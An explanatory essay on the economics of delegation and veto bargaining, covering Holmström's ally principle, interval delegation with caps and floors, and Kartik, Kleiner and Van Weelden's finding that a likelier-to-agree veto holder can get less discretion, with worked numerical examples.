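# Delegation under a veto: how alignment and expertise set the optimal amount of discretion

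## What do delegation, discretion and a veto mean here?

Suppose one party decides how much choice to give a second party, who can veto the result. Should the second party get more choice or less when the two probably agree?

The economics of delegation, which goes back to Bengt Holmström's work of 1977, studies a boss who leaves decisions to a better informed subordinate. In that theory, the subordinate normally gets more discretion the more closely the two agree. The theory of veto bargaining studies cases where one side makes proposals and another has to approve them. Its foundation is *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), which studies public spending that voters must approve. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) combines the two theories and finds instead that a veto holder who is more likely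 to agree gets less discretion.

The *principal* decides how much choice to leave to another party. When the other side has to approve the result, the principal is also called the *proposer*. The *agent* picks from the actions the principal permits, which form the *delegation set*, or menu. A *veto holder* can block an action, which leaves the *status quo* in place. *Discretion* is the size of the menu, where one menu counts as larger than another if it contains every action in the other and at least one more. Some menus therefore can't be ranked. For example, neither {0.3, 1} nor {0.6, 1} contains the other, so neither gives more discretion. This is one reason why much of the theory uses menus that are unbroken ranges.

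### Preferences on a line

The models place all possible actions on a line, which might represent the size of a budget, the severity of a criminal charge or the quality of a product. Each party has an *ideal point*, the action it likes best. Its preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that of two actions on the same side of the ideal point, it prefers the nearer one. Romer and Rosenthal derive this shape from ordinary assumptions about taxpayers. A voter values both her own consumption and the public service, but more of the service costs her more in tax, so her satisfaction rises with spending up to some level and then falls.

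The models also assume that preferences are symmetric, so a party ranks actions only by their distance from its ideal point. Single-peaked preferences alone don't determine how it ranks two actions on opposite sides of that point. Miller (2017) makes the same assumption in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, a handbook chapter on presidents and legislatures. Each actor there prefers whichever of two points is closer to its ideal point, and is indifferent if they are equally far away.

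In this kind of bargaining, both sides can gain from the same change, whereas in splitting a sum of money one side's gain is always the other's loss. For example, on a scale that sets the status quo at 0 and the proposer's ideal at 1, the veto holder's ideal might be 0.45. Both sides would then welcome a move from 0 to 0.45 and disagree only about how much further to go.

The status quo, 0, represents different things in different settings. For a customer it is leaving the shop without buying, and for a jury it is acquittal. In the Oregon school referendums that Romer and Rosenthal describe, it was a fall-back budget set by a formula in state law, based roughly on the district's spending in 1916 with 6 per cent added for every year since. The proposer could not change it. This is the usual assumption, and it matters because a proposer who could worsen the status quo would have another way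 to get what he wants.

The models must also specify how much a party loses when the outcome misses its ideal point. Under *linear loss* the harm equals the distance, and under *quadratic loss* it equals the distance squared. The choice matters when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a proposer whose ideal is 1 compares a certain 0.5 with a coin toss between 0 and 1. With linear loss, his expected loss is 0.5 either way, so he is indifferent. With quadratic loss, he loses 0.25 from the certain 0.5 and an average of 0.5 from the coin toss, so he prefers the certain outcome. A proposer who does not know whether his offer will pass faces this kind of gamble. The curvature of the veto holder's loss matters much less, because when she picks among sure options she takes the one nearest her ideal, whatever formula describes her loss.

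### A menu without payments

In much of contract theory, the principal can induce the agent to choose well by making payments depend on the agent's action. Delegation theory excludes such payments. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) study a principal who cannot commit to payments that depend on the decision, and show that his contracting problem reduces to choosing a set of permitted decisions.

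The reduction covers any procedure whose rules the principal can commit to and which involves no lotteries. Suppose he designs one with questionnaires and several rounds of talks, ending in an action that depends on the agent's answers. An agent who understands the procedure will give whatever answers lead to the action she likes best among those it can produce. The principal would get the same result by listing those actions and letting her pick. Kartik and colleagues also allow for lotteries, and give conditions under which they do not help.

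A menu can be explicit, like the list of candidates that a search committee sends to management, or implicit. As Kartik and colleagues point out, a bill that authorises spending of at most *x* lets the executive who carries it out choose any amount from nothing to *x*.

The models assume that the proposer controls the options, so even a veto holder who knows what she wants needs the proposer to offer her a menu. This assumption is reasonable in many settings. A manager may know what sort of person she wants to hire but lack the time to find candidates, and a customer cannot buy a product that the salesperson says is out of stock.

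### When the proposer knows what the other side wants

Romer and Rosenthal's original proposer was an official, such as a school superintendent, who wanted the largest budget that a majority of voters would pass. He knew their preferences and made one take-it-or-leave-it proposal. Later work reduces this to two people, a proposer and a veto holder. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2019), a set of slides that preceded the article of the same name, gives the solution. The status quo is 0, the proposer's ideal is 1, the veto holder's ideal is *v*, and both know *v*.

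The veto holder accepts an action *a* if it is no further from *v* than 0 is. For a positive *v*, this means any *a* between 0 and 2*v*. (The model has her accept when she is indifferent. Otherwise the proposer would offer slightly less, and nothing else would change.) The proposer wants to get as close to 1 as he can. If *v* is at least 1/2, then 2*v* is at least 1, so he offers 1 and she accepts. If *v* is between 0 and 1/2, he offers 2*v*. If *v* is negative, she rejects every offer above 0, so he can't get any closer to 1.

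| Veto holder's ideal *v* | Actions she accepts | Outcome | Her distance from the outcome | Her distance from the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.4 to 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | 0 to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 to 1.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the row for 0.45, the proposer offers 0.9. He gives up only a tenth of the distance between the status quo and his ideal, and the veto holder is exactly as well off as under the status quo. The slides' claim that the proposer "extracts all surplus" in this model is right for every *v* up to 1/2. Above 1/2 the veto holder gains, but only because she prefers the proposer's favourite action to the status quo.

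No veto ever occurs here, but the right to veto can still change what the proposer offers. Miller shows this by comparing a legislature that looks ahead with one that simply passes its favourite bill. If the veto holder is at *v* = 0.45, the legislature that passes its favourite bill would offer 1. The veto holder would block it because 1 is further from her position (0.55) than 0 is (0.45), and both would be stuck at 0 although both prefer, say, 0.7. The legislature that looks ahead anticipates the veto and offers 0.9 instead. How much the veto constrains the proposer depends on where its holder stands relative to the status quo. Someone at 0.8 dislikes 0 so much that she would accept even 1, so her veto has no effect, while someone at 0.2 forces the proposer to settle for 0.4.

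The status quo matters for the same reason. If it moves from 0 to 0.2 while *v* stays at 0.45, the most she will accept drops from 0.9 to 0.7, because refusing is now less bad for her. This is the main finding of Romer and Rosenthal, who illustrate it with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a new one the voters will approve.

When the proposer knows *v*, he gains nothing by giving the veto holder discretion, that is, a menu instead of a single offer. Suppose *v* is 0.45 and he adds 0.6 to his offer of 0.9. The veto holder takes 0.6, and he loses 0.3. More generally, when *v* is at most 1/2, any action he adds to the offer of 2*v* either has no effect, because she ignores it, or hurts him, because every action she prefers to 2*v* lies between 0 and 2*v* and so is further from his ideal. When *v* is above 1/2, he already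 gets his ideal of 1 with a single offer.

If the proposer is unsure of the veto holder's ideal point, his offer may fail. Suppose he offers 0.9 because he thinks her ideal point is 0.45. If it is really 0.4, she accepts nothing above 0.8, so she rejects the offer and the outcome is 0. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining (2023)*, a later paper built on the same model, notes that a single proposal is generally no longer the best arrangement when the veto holder has private information about her ideal point.

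### Two reasons for leaving room

A principal might leave an agent some choice because the agent knows something he needs to know. This is Holmström's case, which Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, summarise as a tradeoff. The right decision depends on circumstances that the agent can see and the principal cannot. He has to let her choose to make use of what she sees, but she will then lean towards her own preferences. A chief executive who relies on a division manager faces this tradeoff, as does a politician who relies on a policy adviser. *Expertise* is the technical word for the agent's private information that bears on what the principal himself wants.

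The proposer might also give the veto holder discretion because she can reject his proposal. In that case, her private information concerns only her own ideal point, and the proposer wants 1 whatever that point is.

In both models, the principal grants discretion only because he lacks information that the other side has. In the expertise model, he does not know which action is best. If he learned everything the agent knows, he would change his mind about the best action, order it, and no longer need the agent's judgement. In the veto model, he knows he wants 1 but not which offers the vetoer will accept. If he learned what she knows, he would make the toughest offer she would accept, which is Romer and Rosenthal's 2*v*.

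In real relationships, expertise and a veto are often both reasons to give someone discretion. The US Congress gives discretion to a president whose agencies know more than it does about how a programme will work, and who can also veto the bill. Kartik and colleagues expect both reasons to apply in politics and warn that this makes their prediction hard to test there.

### Two things that "aligned" can mean

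In the expertise model, alignment means a small *bias*, which is the distance between what the agent wants and what the principal wants in the same circumstances. If the principal would like to spend 50 when demand is low and 80 when it is high, and the agent would like to spend 55 and 85, her bias is 5 in both cases. The principal usually knows the agent's bias but not whether demand is high or low.

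In the veto model, the proposer has only a belief about where *v* lies, so he does not know the gap. *Ex-ante alignment* is the probability he assigns to *v* being near his own ideal. Two veto holders with the same *v* can therefore differ in ex-ante alignment if one has a reputation for agreeing and the other does not.

Kartik and colleagues say alignment has increased when the proposer's beliefs about *v* undergo a *likelihood-ratio shift*, a demanding condition that requires every higher value to become more likely relative to every lower one. Suppose the proposer thinks *v* is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and then learns something that changes these to 20, 30 and 50 per cent. This meets the condition, because the odds of 0.8 against 0.2 rise from 2:5 to 5:2, and the odds of 0.5 against 0.2 and of 0.8 against 0.5 rise too. Only values between 0 and 1 count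 for the comparison, since a veto holder whose ideal lies beyond 1 will take 1 anyway.

### Where the veto sits

The veto can belong to the party who receives the menu. For example, a salesperson decides which products to show, and the customer buys one of them or leaves. The customer is both agent and veto holder, and her veto limits what the salesperson can achieve. Kartik and colleagues study this arrangement.

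The principal can hold the veto. For example, an editor tells a staff writer which subjects she may cover and keeps the right to reject the finished article. The veto gives the principal more power over the agent, because he can refuse a particular result as well as restrict the agent's choices beforehand.

The veto can also belong to a third party. For example, a homeowner sets some limits and lets an architect design an extension within them. The planning office can refuse permission, in which case the house stays as it was. Neither the owner nor the architect controls the planning office, and both have reason to think about what it will accept.

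### Floors and caps

Under common assumptions, the expertise model and the veto model both lead to a menu that is an unbroken range, which economists call *interval delegation*. The principal trims one end of the range in the expertise model and the opposite end in the veto model.

In the expertise model, the agent typically prefers higher actions than the principal does, so the principal sets a cap and lets her choose any action up to it. A lower cap means less discretion. Ball and Gao show that for an informed agent the best cap falls as her bias grows, which is one version of the *ally principle*.

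In the veto model the proposer wants high actions, so he sets a floor *c* and permits every action from *c* to 1. With a floor of 0.6, a veto holder whose ideal point is 0.7 chooses 0.7, one at 0.4 chooses 0.6, and one at 0.2 prefers the status quo and vetoes. Raising the floor gives the veto holder less discretion, whereas raising the threshold for an expert agent gives the agent more. At *c* = 0 the proposer permits every action between the status quo and his own ideal, which is called *full delegation*. At *c* = 1 he offers only his ideal point, which is called *no compromise*.

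## Why does an expert agent get more discretion when it is better aligned?

In the expertise model, the principal lets the agent choose any action up to a cap. He must choose how high to set the cap, and he should set it lower the more biased the agent is. Holmström set out this problem in 1977 and published it in 1984 in *On The Theory of Delegation*. The agent observes the *state*, meaning the facts that determine which action is best. The principal knows only how likely each state is, though he does know the agent's bias, an assumption that a later section drops.

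### The best cap

Economists usually start with a simple case in which the state *s* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal's ideal action is *s*, the agent's is *s* + *b*, and both have quadratic loss.

Under a cap *c*, the agent takes *s* + *b* if the cap allows it, and otherwise takes *c*. When *s* is below *c* − *b*, she therefore gets her own ideal and the principal loses *b*². When *s* is above *c* − *b*, she takes *c* and he loses (*c* − *s*)². Averaging over all the states gives his expected loss:

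L(*c*) = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + ∫ (*c* − *s*)² d*s* = *b*²*c* − (2/3)*b*³ + (1/3)(1 − *c*)³

The integral runs from *c* − *b* to 1. (The formula holds for caps between *b* and 1 + *b*. A lower cap would bind in every state, and a higher one in none.) If the principal raises the cap slightly, his expected loss changes at the rate

*b*² − (1 − *c*)².

Each term comes from a different group of states. In states between *c* − *b* and *c*, the agent takes *c* although the principal wants less, so a higher cap hurts him. The harm over this range of length *b* adds up to *b*². In states between *c* and 1, he wants more than *c*, so a higher cap helps him. The benefit over this range of length 1 − *c* adds up to (1 − *c*)². In states below *c* − *b*, the agent already gets her ideal, so raising the cap changes nothing. The best cap makes the harm equal the benefit, so *c* = 1 − *b*.

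A larger bias lowers the cap because it adds states in which the agent takes the cap although the principal would prefer something lower.

| Bias *b* | Best cap | Share of states in which she gets her ideal | His expected loss with the best cap | His expected loss with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 80% | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 60% | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 20% | 0.075 | 0.160 |
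| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.083 | 0.250 |

If the principal decided alone, he would choose 0.5, his best guess, and his expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. If he delegated to an agent with a bias of 0.4 and set no cap, his expected loss would be twice as large. With a cap of 0.6, it would be slightly smaller than if he decided alone.

At a bias of 1/2 the advantage disappears. The agent then wants an action of 0.5 when the state is 0 and a higher action in every other state, so she would use discretion only to go above 0.5. Under the best cap she therefore always chooses 0.5, which is what the principal would have ordered without her. He also orders 0.5 for any larger bias.

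Even a correctly set cap sometimes rules out actions that both parties would prefer. For example, if the bias is 0.2, the cap is 0.8 and the state is 0.95, both would prefer an action above 0.8. But the principal can't make an exception for high states, because only the agent can tell him when the state is high, and she would also say it was high when it was 0.7.

### Holmström's general result

The ally principle does not depend on the uniform distribution and quadratic loss behind the formula 1 − *b*. Holmström showed more generally that if the principal may offer only unbroken ranges, an agent whose ideal is closer to the principal's in every state gets at least as much discretion as one whose ideal is further away. He studied ranges because they are simple, they need little monitoring, and organisations use them all the time.

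The result is easy to check when the agent always wants a higher action than the principal does. The principal then uses only a cap, because a floor could only push her action further up. We can compare what happens with a mildly biased agent and a strongly biased one, in the same state, when he raises the cap from, say, 0.6 to 0.7. If the cap of 0.6 binds only the strongly biased agent, raising it moves her action further from the principal's ideal and leaves the other agent's action unchanged. If it binds both, the strongly biased agent moves up at least as far as the other, and any extra movement takes her further past the principal's ideal. So raising the cap is no better for the principal with the strongly biased agent than with the mildly biased one. This holds in every state, so the result doesn't depend on how likely the different states are or exactly how his loss grows with distance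 from his ideal.

Ball and Gao give a rule for setting the cap in a family of models that includes quadratic loss. The cap should be the action the principal would choose if he knew only that the state was one in which the cap binds. For example, with a uniform state and a bias of 0.2, a cap of 0.8 binds whenever the state is above 0.6, and the average state above 0.6 is 0.8.

### When is a range the best menu?

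A principal who may offer any menu could also leave a hole in the middle, but this never helps in the uniform case. Suppose the agent's bias is 0.2 and the principal forbids everything between 0.5 and 0.6. An agent who wanted 0.53 now takes 0.5, and one who wanted 0.57 takes 0.6. These changes cancel out, so the agent's decisions are still 0.2 too high on average, but they now follow the state less closely. A hole of width *g* adds *g*²/12 to the principal's expected loss in the states it affects.

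With other distributions the movements may not cancel out. If lower states are much more common than higher ones, the hole pushes the agent down more often than up, and the principal may gain because the agent was already choosing too high. Ball and Gao's condition for ruling this out when the bias is constant is that the probability density of the state must not fall at a proportional rate faster than 1/*b*. This allows the density to fall by up to 39 per cent over each tenth of the line when the bias is 0.2, but by only 22 per cent when it is 0.4.

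The condition is easier to meet when the bias is small. This fits Alonso and Matouschek's more general finding that a single range is optimal when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned, which they prove for general distributions and for biases that vary with the state.

A varying bias can make a range a bad choice even with a uniform state. For example, the principal's ideal action might rise from 0 to 1 with the state, while an overly cautious agent's rises only from 0.4 to 0.6. She wants 0.4 more than he does in state 0 and 0.4 less in state 1, so her average bias is zero. The best range for him lets her choose her ideal action in every state, and his expected loss is 0.053. If he instead permits only 0.25 and 0.75, she picks 0.25 when the state is below one half and 0.75 when it is above, and his loss falls to 0.021. Without the middle actions, small changes in her ideal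 can lead to large changes in what she does. Ball and Gao credit Melumad and Shibano (1991) with the general result that a two-action menu is best when the bias is sensitive enough to the state.

Holes make the ally principle hard to apply because menus with holes in different places usually can't be ranked by discretion. One can still ask the separate question of which agent the principal would prefer.

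### A small number of possible states

Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, found that the ally principle can fail when the state can take only a few evenly spaced values, even if the other standard assumptions hold (constant bias, quadratic losses and equally likely states).

In their example, a jury hears evidence that might clear the defendant of murder, prove the defendant guilty, or show that there was a murder but leave it doubtful whether the defendant committed it. Jurors who are too eager to reach a verdict may settle the doubtful case by convicting on a lesser charge such as manslaughter. Judges therefore instruct jurors to convict on a charge only if they agree that that particular offence took place. This rules out the compromise, so the jury has to choose between murder and acquittal, and it will acquit unless the evidence is strong.

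The same thing happens in the model. Suppose the state is 0, 0.5 or 1, the agent's bias is 0.25, and the principal permits only 0, 0.5 and 1. Assume that the agent chooses the lower action when she is indifferent between two. In state 0 she would like 0.25, which is halfway between 0 and 0.5, so she takes 0. In state 0.5 she is indifferent between 0.5 and 1, so she takes 0.5. The principal gets what he wants in every state. If he had also permitted 0.25, she would have taken it in state 0.

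For larger biases this is no longer possible, because an agent with a bias of 0.4 would choose 0.5 in state 0. The principal has to raise the options to keep her from choosing the next one up. Anesi and Seidmann's formula gives the following menus for three states.

| Bias | Actions the principal permits |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| 0.325 | 0.05, 0.6, 1.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.1, 0.7, 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.3, 0.9 |
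| 0.8 | 0.5 |

When the bias goes from 0.325 to 0.4, every option moves up and none disappears. Neither menu contains the other, so the more biased agent does not have less discretion. The principle also fails here if we measure discretion by how much the agent's decisions vary. With three states, the variance rises slightly with the bias between 0.25 and 0.5, from 0.167 at a bias of 0.25 to 0.169 at 0.4.

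The principle does hold at certain critical levels of bias. When the bias passes 0.5, the principal drops the highest option and keeps the other two. The principle also holds in a looser sense for large changes in bias, since the menu for 0.6 has fewer options, spaced closer together, than the menu for 0.4.

The exception comes from the gaps between the states. Because the agent's ideal jumps from one value to the next, the principal can space his options so that she is barely unwilling to choose the next higher one. When her bias changes a little, he has to adjust all of them. As the number of states grows, the gaps shrink and the best menu approaches the range from *b* to 1 − *b*, which is Holmström's answer without the low actions that the agent would never choose. I therefore don't think the result shows that small increases in bias should leave discretion unchanged in general. The result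 matters most where the facts come in a few distinct kinds, as they may for a jury.

Even in this model, the principal prefers to appoint the less biased agent. If he gives her the menu he designed for a more biased agent, she strictly prefers the lower of two neighbouring options in the lower states where the more biased agent was indifferent. He can therefore move the lowest option closer to 0. An earlier version of the paper, Anesi and Seidmann (2009), called the principal's preference for appointing the less biased agent the "ally principle" and treated the amount of discretion separately. A less biased agent often gets more discretion too, but in this model only the preference for appointing her holds for every change in bias.

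The spaces between states also explain why a principal can do better with a less expert agent. In Holmström's uniform case with a bias of 0.2, a fully informed agent under the best cap leaves the principal with an expected loss of 0.029. Another agent has the same bias but can tell only whether the state is above or below one half, and she is permitted to choose either 0.25 or 0.75. When the state is low, her best guess at it is 0.25, so she would like 0.45, which is nearer to 0.25 than to 0.75. She therefore correctly picks 0.25, and by the same reasoning she picks 0.75 when the state is high. The principal's expected loss is only 0.021, because she knows too little to shade each decision upwards. Anesi and Seidmann, building on work by Ivanov (2010), find that some less informed agent beats an expert with the same bias whenever the bias is intermediate and there are at least four states,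 although the principal still relies on what a given agent knows.

### An agent who has to find things out

In Holmström's model, the agent knows the state from the start, but many real agents have to learn it. A policy adviser may need months of research before she knows more than the politician who appointed her, and he gets much of the benefit of her effort. Aghion and Tirole (1997) observed that discretion can encourage such effort, since an agent has little reason to study a decision she can't affect. But the principal also has to consider what the agent will do if she doesn't make the effort.

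Szalay (2005), whose model Ball and Gao extend, showed that even when an agent has no bias, the principal does better under certain conditions on the cost of information by forbidding actions near the one both consider best before anyone has done any research. This conflicts with the ally principle, under which such an agent should be free to do anything.

Suppose again that the state is uniform between 0 and 1. An unbiased agent who learns nothing will choose 0.5 and expect a loss of 0.083, whereas one who learns the state loses nothing, so learning is worth 0.083 to her. Now suppose the menu excludes everything between 0.4 and 0.6. If she remains ignorant, she has to choose 0.4 or 0.6, and her expected loss rises to 0.093. If she learns the state, she loses something only when it falls inside the gap, and her expected loss is less than 0.001. Learning is now worth nearly 0.093, so she will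 put more effort into it. The restriction increases her effort by removing the safe choice, much like telling an adviser that "leave things roughly as they are" is not an acceptable recommendation.

The disadvantage is that the principal also suffers when the agent's research fails. Ball and Gao show that a little bias in the agent can help the principal here. In their model, the agent chooses how much effort to make, and her effort determines the probability that she learns the state rather than nothing.

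With the menu that has a hole between 0.4 and 0.6, if the unbiased agent's research fails and she picks 0.4, she is 0.1 away from the principal's best guess of 0.5. If the agent instead has a bias of 0.05, the principal can shift the whole menu up by 0.05, so that the hole lies between 0.45 and 0.65. Her options are the same as before relative to her own preferences, so she makes the same effort. If her research fails, she is indifferent between 0.45 and 0.65 and picks 0.45 (ties are again resolved in the principal's favour), which is only 0.05 away from his best guess. The bias lets him remove her favourite safe choice while keeping an option closer to his own.

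In exchange, her decisions are 0.05 too high when she learns the state. This raises his expected loss by 0.0025 in those cases, while the better decision after a failure lowers it by 0.0075. He gains overall unless her research succeeds more than three quarters of the time. For a very small bias the comparison is even more favourable, because the reduction in loss is roughly proportional to the bias and the increase is proportional to its square.

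Ball and Gao prove that this benefit exists for a range of cost functions when losses are quadratic and the distribution of states is symmetric, but it is small in their main numerical example. The principal's preferred bias there is never more than about 0.045, whereas delegation to an informed agent is worthwhile for any bias up to 0.5, so at most the lowest 9 per cent of that range is "too aligned". Even when the cost of research is close to the level at which he gains most, having an agent with his preferred bias instead of an unbiased one is worth only about as much to him as removing a bias of 0.027 from an agent who already knows the state. The benefit also depends on the hole in the agent's permitted range, because with an unbroken range, less bias both improves her decisions and makes learning more attractive to her, so the principal wants as little bias as possible.

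This seems to me a real but small exception to the ally principle. It shows that a perfectly aligned agent may need a restricted menu and may not be the best appointment, but it gives no reason to prefer a heavily biased agent.

*Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) gives a different reason for appointing someone who disagrees. The agent wants the same thing as the principal but has a different opinion about which state is likely. Suppose a president appoints a minister to choose between two policies, one of which will turn out to be right. Everyone gets 1 if the minister chooses correctly and 0 otherwise. The minister can investigate to find out which policy is right, but this reduces her own payoff by 0.3. The president is 80 per cent sure that it is policy R. A minister who shares this view expects 0.8 from choosing R straight away and 0.7 from investigating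 first, so she doesn't investigate. A minister who is only 60 per cent sure expects 0.6 from choosing R straight away and 0.7 from investigating, so she investigates. From the president's point of view, appointing the doubtful minister raises the chance of a correct decision from 80 to 100 per cent.

Both ministers in this example have full discretion, with no hole in the menu. The doubtful one does better only because she thinks she has more to learn. If this were the only consideration, the president should look for the most uncertain minister available, someone who gives each policy a 50 per cent chance.

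Ilinov and colleagues then let the agent decide which facts to look into as well as how hard to look. Disagreement can now hurt the principal, because an agent who starts from different beliefs looks for different evidence and sometimes chooses an action that the principal, given his own beliefs, would not have wanted. They find that the best agent leans the same way as the principal but less strongly, and that choosing such an agent typically works better than restricting the choices of one who shares the principal's beliefs.

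## What should a proposer offer a veto holder whose preferences are unknown?

A proposer who knows the veto holder's ideal point *v* makes the offer he likes best among those she will accept. If he doesn't know *v*, he risks making an offer she will veto or conceding more than he needs to. Kartik and colleagues work out what he should offer in that case.

In their model, the status quo is 0 and the proposer's ideal is 1, as before, but only the veto holder knows her ideal, *v*. The proposer believes it follows a distribution *F*, where *F*(*v*) is the probability that her ideal is *v* or lower. The slope of *F* is the density *f*(*v*), which is high where ideal points are common. The proposer's utility *u*(*a*) depends only on the action *a*. It peaks at 1 and is concave, so each further step towards 1 is worth no more to him than the last.

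One of their applications is a salesperson who decides which products to show a customer. Products range in quality from 0 to 1, and product *a* costs *a*²/2. A customer of type *v* values it at *va*, so she gains *va* − *a*²/2 if she buys it. For example, a customer with *v* = 0.6 gains 0.18 from product 0.6, and 0.16 from either 0.4 or 0.8. She therefore wants the product closest to 0.6. Leaving without buying is worth the same to her as product 0. The salesperson earns more commission on better products, so he wants to sell product 1 to everyone. If his commission is proportional to quality, he has linear loss and cares only about the average quality he sells, counting a customer who leaves as a sale of 0.

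### One product or several

If the salesperson shows only product 0.6, customers with *v* above 0.3 buy it and the rest leave. If he also shows everything between 0.6 and 1, customers with *v* below 0.6 behave as before, because 0.6 is still the product nearest their ideal. Customers with *v* above 0.6 switch to a higher product, which both they and he prefer. The range from 0.6 to 1 is therefore better for him than the single product, and the same argument works for any single offer between 0 and 1.

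The proposer should always show product 1, since anyone who picks it would otherwise have bought something worse for the proposer. He also has no reason to show products beyond 1, even if they exist.

Adding a lower product brings in some customers who would have left, but others switch to it from a higher one. Suppose he already shows everything from 0.6 to 1 and adds product 0.5. Customers with *v* between 0.25 and 0.3, who would have left, now buy it, and he gains 0.5 from each. Customers with *v* between 0.3 and 0.55, who would have bought 0.6, switch to 0.5, and he loses 0.1 on each. If *v* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the first group contains 5 per cent of customers and the second 25 per cent. With linear loss, the gain from the first group and the loss from the second are then both 0.025, so he is indifferent. With any other distribution, whether he should add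 0.5 depends on how many customers are in each group.

### Removing products from the middle

The general pattern is easier to see if we start with the full range from 0 to 1 and take products away. If the salesperson removes everything between 0.4 and 0.6, customers with *v* between 0.4 and 0.5 move down to 0.4, and customers with *v* between 0.5 and 0.6 move up to 0.6. He loses on the first group and gains on the second, so with linear loss, whether he gains overall depends on which group is larger.

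Suppose first that the density falls steadily, *f*(*v*) = 2(1 − *v*), so that most customers want cheap products. Then 11 per cent of customers move down and only 9 per cent move up. With a density that rises steadily, *f*(*v*) = 2*v*, the percentages are the other way round. (The formal model requires a positive density everywhere from 0 to 1. These two densities touch zero at one end, which makes no difference here.)

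The same thing happens with a hole of any width, anywhere in the range. He can produce any menu between 0 and 1 by removing holes from the full range one at a time. If the density is falling, every hole lowers the average quality he sells, so he should remove nothing (full delegation). If the density is rising, every hole raises the average, so with linear loss he should remove everything except product 1 (no compromise).

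The table gives the average quality he sells in each case. The last row shows the average he could achieve if he knew each customer's *v* and made her the toughest offer she would accept.

| What he shows | Falling density | Rising density |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from 0 to 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Everything from 0.5 to 1 | 0.323 | 0.677 |
| Only product 1 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| A tailored offer to each customer | 0.583 | 0.917 |

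Offering no compromise can be best even if the density falls in places. With linear loss, Kartik and colleagues require only that the average density over any interval starting at 1/2 is at least as high as the average over any interval ending at 1/2. The point 1/2 matters because a customer who is offered only product 1 buys it if her ideal is above 1/2 and leaves if it is below.

### A proposer who dislikes risk

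Removing products also spreads out the results, since customers who would have bought something in the middle now buy something higher or lower. A salesperson with linear loss doesn't mind this added risk, but one with strictly concave utility does. When the density is falling, removing products also lowers the average result, so every salesperson with concave utility prefers full delegation. When the density is rising, removing products raises the average, and a salesperson with strictly concave utility has to weigh that gain against the added risk.

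This matters most when the salesperson offers only product 1. Suppose he has quadratic loss, *v* is uniform between 0 and 1, and he adds product 0.9 to the offer. Customers with *v* between 0.45 and 0.5 now buy instead of leaving, which reduces his loss from 1 to 0.01 on 5 per cent of customers. Another 45 per cent switch from 1 to 0.9, which raises his loss by only 0.01 each. The total reduction in loss is about eleven times the total increase. If his utility is flat at its peak, as it is with quadratic loss, a very small compromise barely lowers his utility and prevents some vetoes, so offering product 1 alone is never optimal, whatever the distribution of *v*.

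Kartik and colleagues combine the two effects in a general condition. Full delegation is optimal if

κ*F*(*v*) − *u*′(*v*)*f*(*v*)

never falls as *v* goes from 0 to 1. Here *u*′(*v*) is the value to the proposer of a slightly higher action at *v*, and *f*(*v*) is how common such veto holders are. The number κ measures his dislike of risk. It is the smallest value of −*u*″ between 0 and 1, or in other words the least amount of curvature his utility has anywhere in that range. It is 0 for linear loss and 2 for quadratic loss.

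With linear loss, *u*′ is 1 and κ is 0, so the expression is −*f*(*v*) and the condition is that the density must not rise. A positive κ makes the condition easier to meet, because κ*F*(*v*) rises with *v* and can offset some increase in the density.

A small hole of width *g* around *v* shows where the condition comes from when the proposer's loss is linear, quadratic or a mixture of the two. The hole raises the average action by about *f*′(*v*)*g*³/24, and each unit of this increase raises his payoff by *u*′(*v*). The extra spread lowers his payoff by about κ*f*(*v*)*g*³/12. The hole therefore benefits him only if *u*′(*v*)*f*′(*v*) is more than 2κ*f*(*v*), which is exactly when the expression in the condition is falling. For these proposers the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

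With quadratic loss, the density may rise at a proportional rate of up to 2/(1 − *v*). A density that rises linearly from 0.5 at *v* = 0 to 1.5 at *v* = 1 meets this condition, so the salesperson should show every product even though high-end customers are three times as common as low-end ones. The density 2*v* fails the condition because it rises too fast, but only for *v* below 1/3.

A sufficiently risk-averse proposer should therefore choose full delegation. His coefficient of risk aversion, −*u*″/*u*′, is high enough if it is everywhere at least as large as the fastest proportional rise in the density. Kartik and colleagues point out that, with quadratic loss and no lotteries, their condition follows from an earlier result of Alonso and Matouschek. The earlier model has no veto, but the mathematics of holes is the same in both.

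### What the customer gains

Under full delegation, every customer with an ideal between 0 and 1 gets exactly what she wants, even though the salesperson decides what to show and can commit to selling nothing else. With the falling density, he sells an average quality of 0.333, compared with 0.583 if he knew each customer's *v*.

Private information usually causes waste as well as shifting gains from one side to the other. A seller who can't tell which buyers are keen sets a price that drives some less keen buyers away, even though both sides would have gained from a sale. Full delegation avoids this waste. Every customer willing to buy something the salesperson wants to sell makes a purchase, and no change could make the salesperson better off without making a customer worse off.

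If the salesperson could show only one product, both he and the customer would do worse. With the falling density and linear loss, his best single product is 2/3. It drives away 56 per cent of customers, and the average quality he sells is 0.296, counting lost customers as zero. Showing every product from 2/3 to 1 raises this average to 0.309, and showing all products raises it to 0.333. In their slides, Kartik and colleagues state that the best range never starts above the best single offer. Lowering the bottom of a range loses him less than lowering a single offer, because customers who want something better can still buy it. Moving from the best single offer to the best range therefore helps the salesperson and never hurts the customer.

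Full delegation is optimal only if the customer might want almost nothing. Suppose the salesperson knows that *v* is at least 0.3. Every customer will then accept product 0.6 rather than leave, so he should remove everything below 0.6. Customers with *v* between 0.3 and 0.6 then buy 0.6, and nobody is driven away. This holds whatever the shape of the density.

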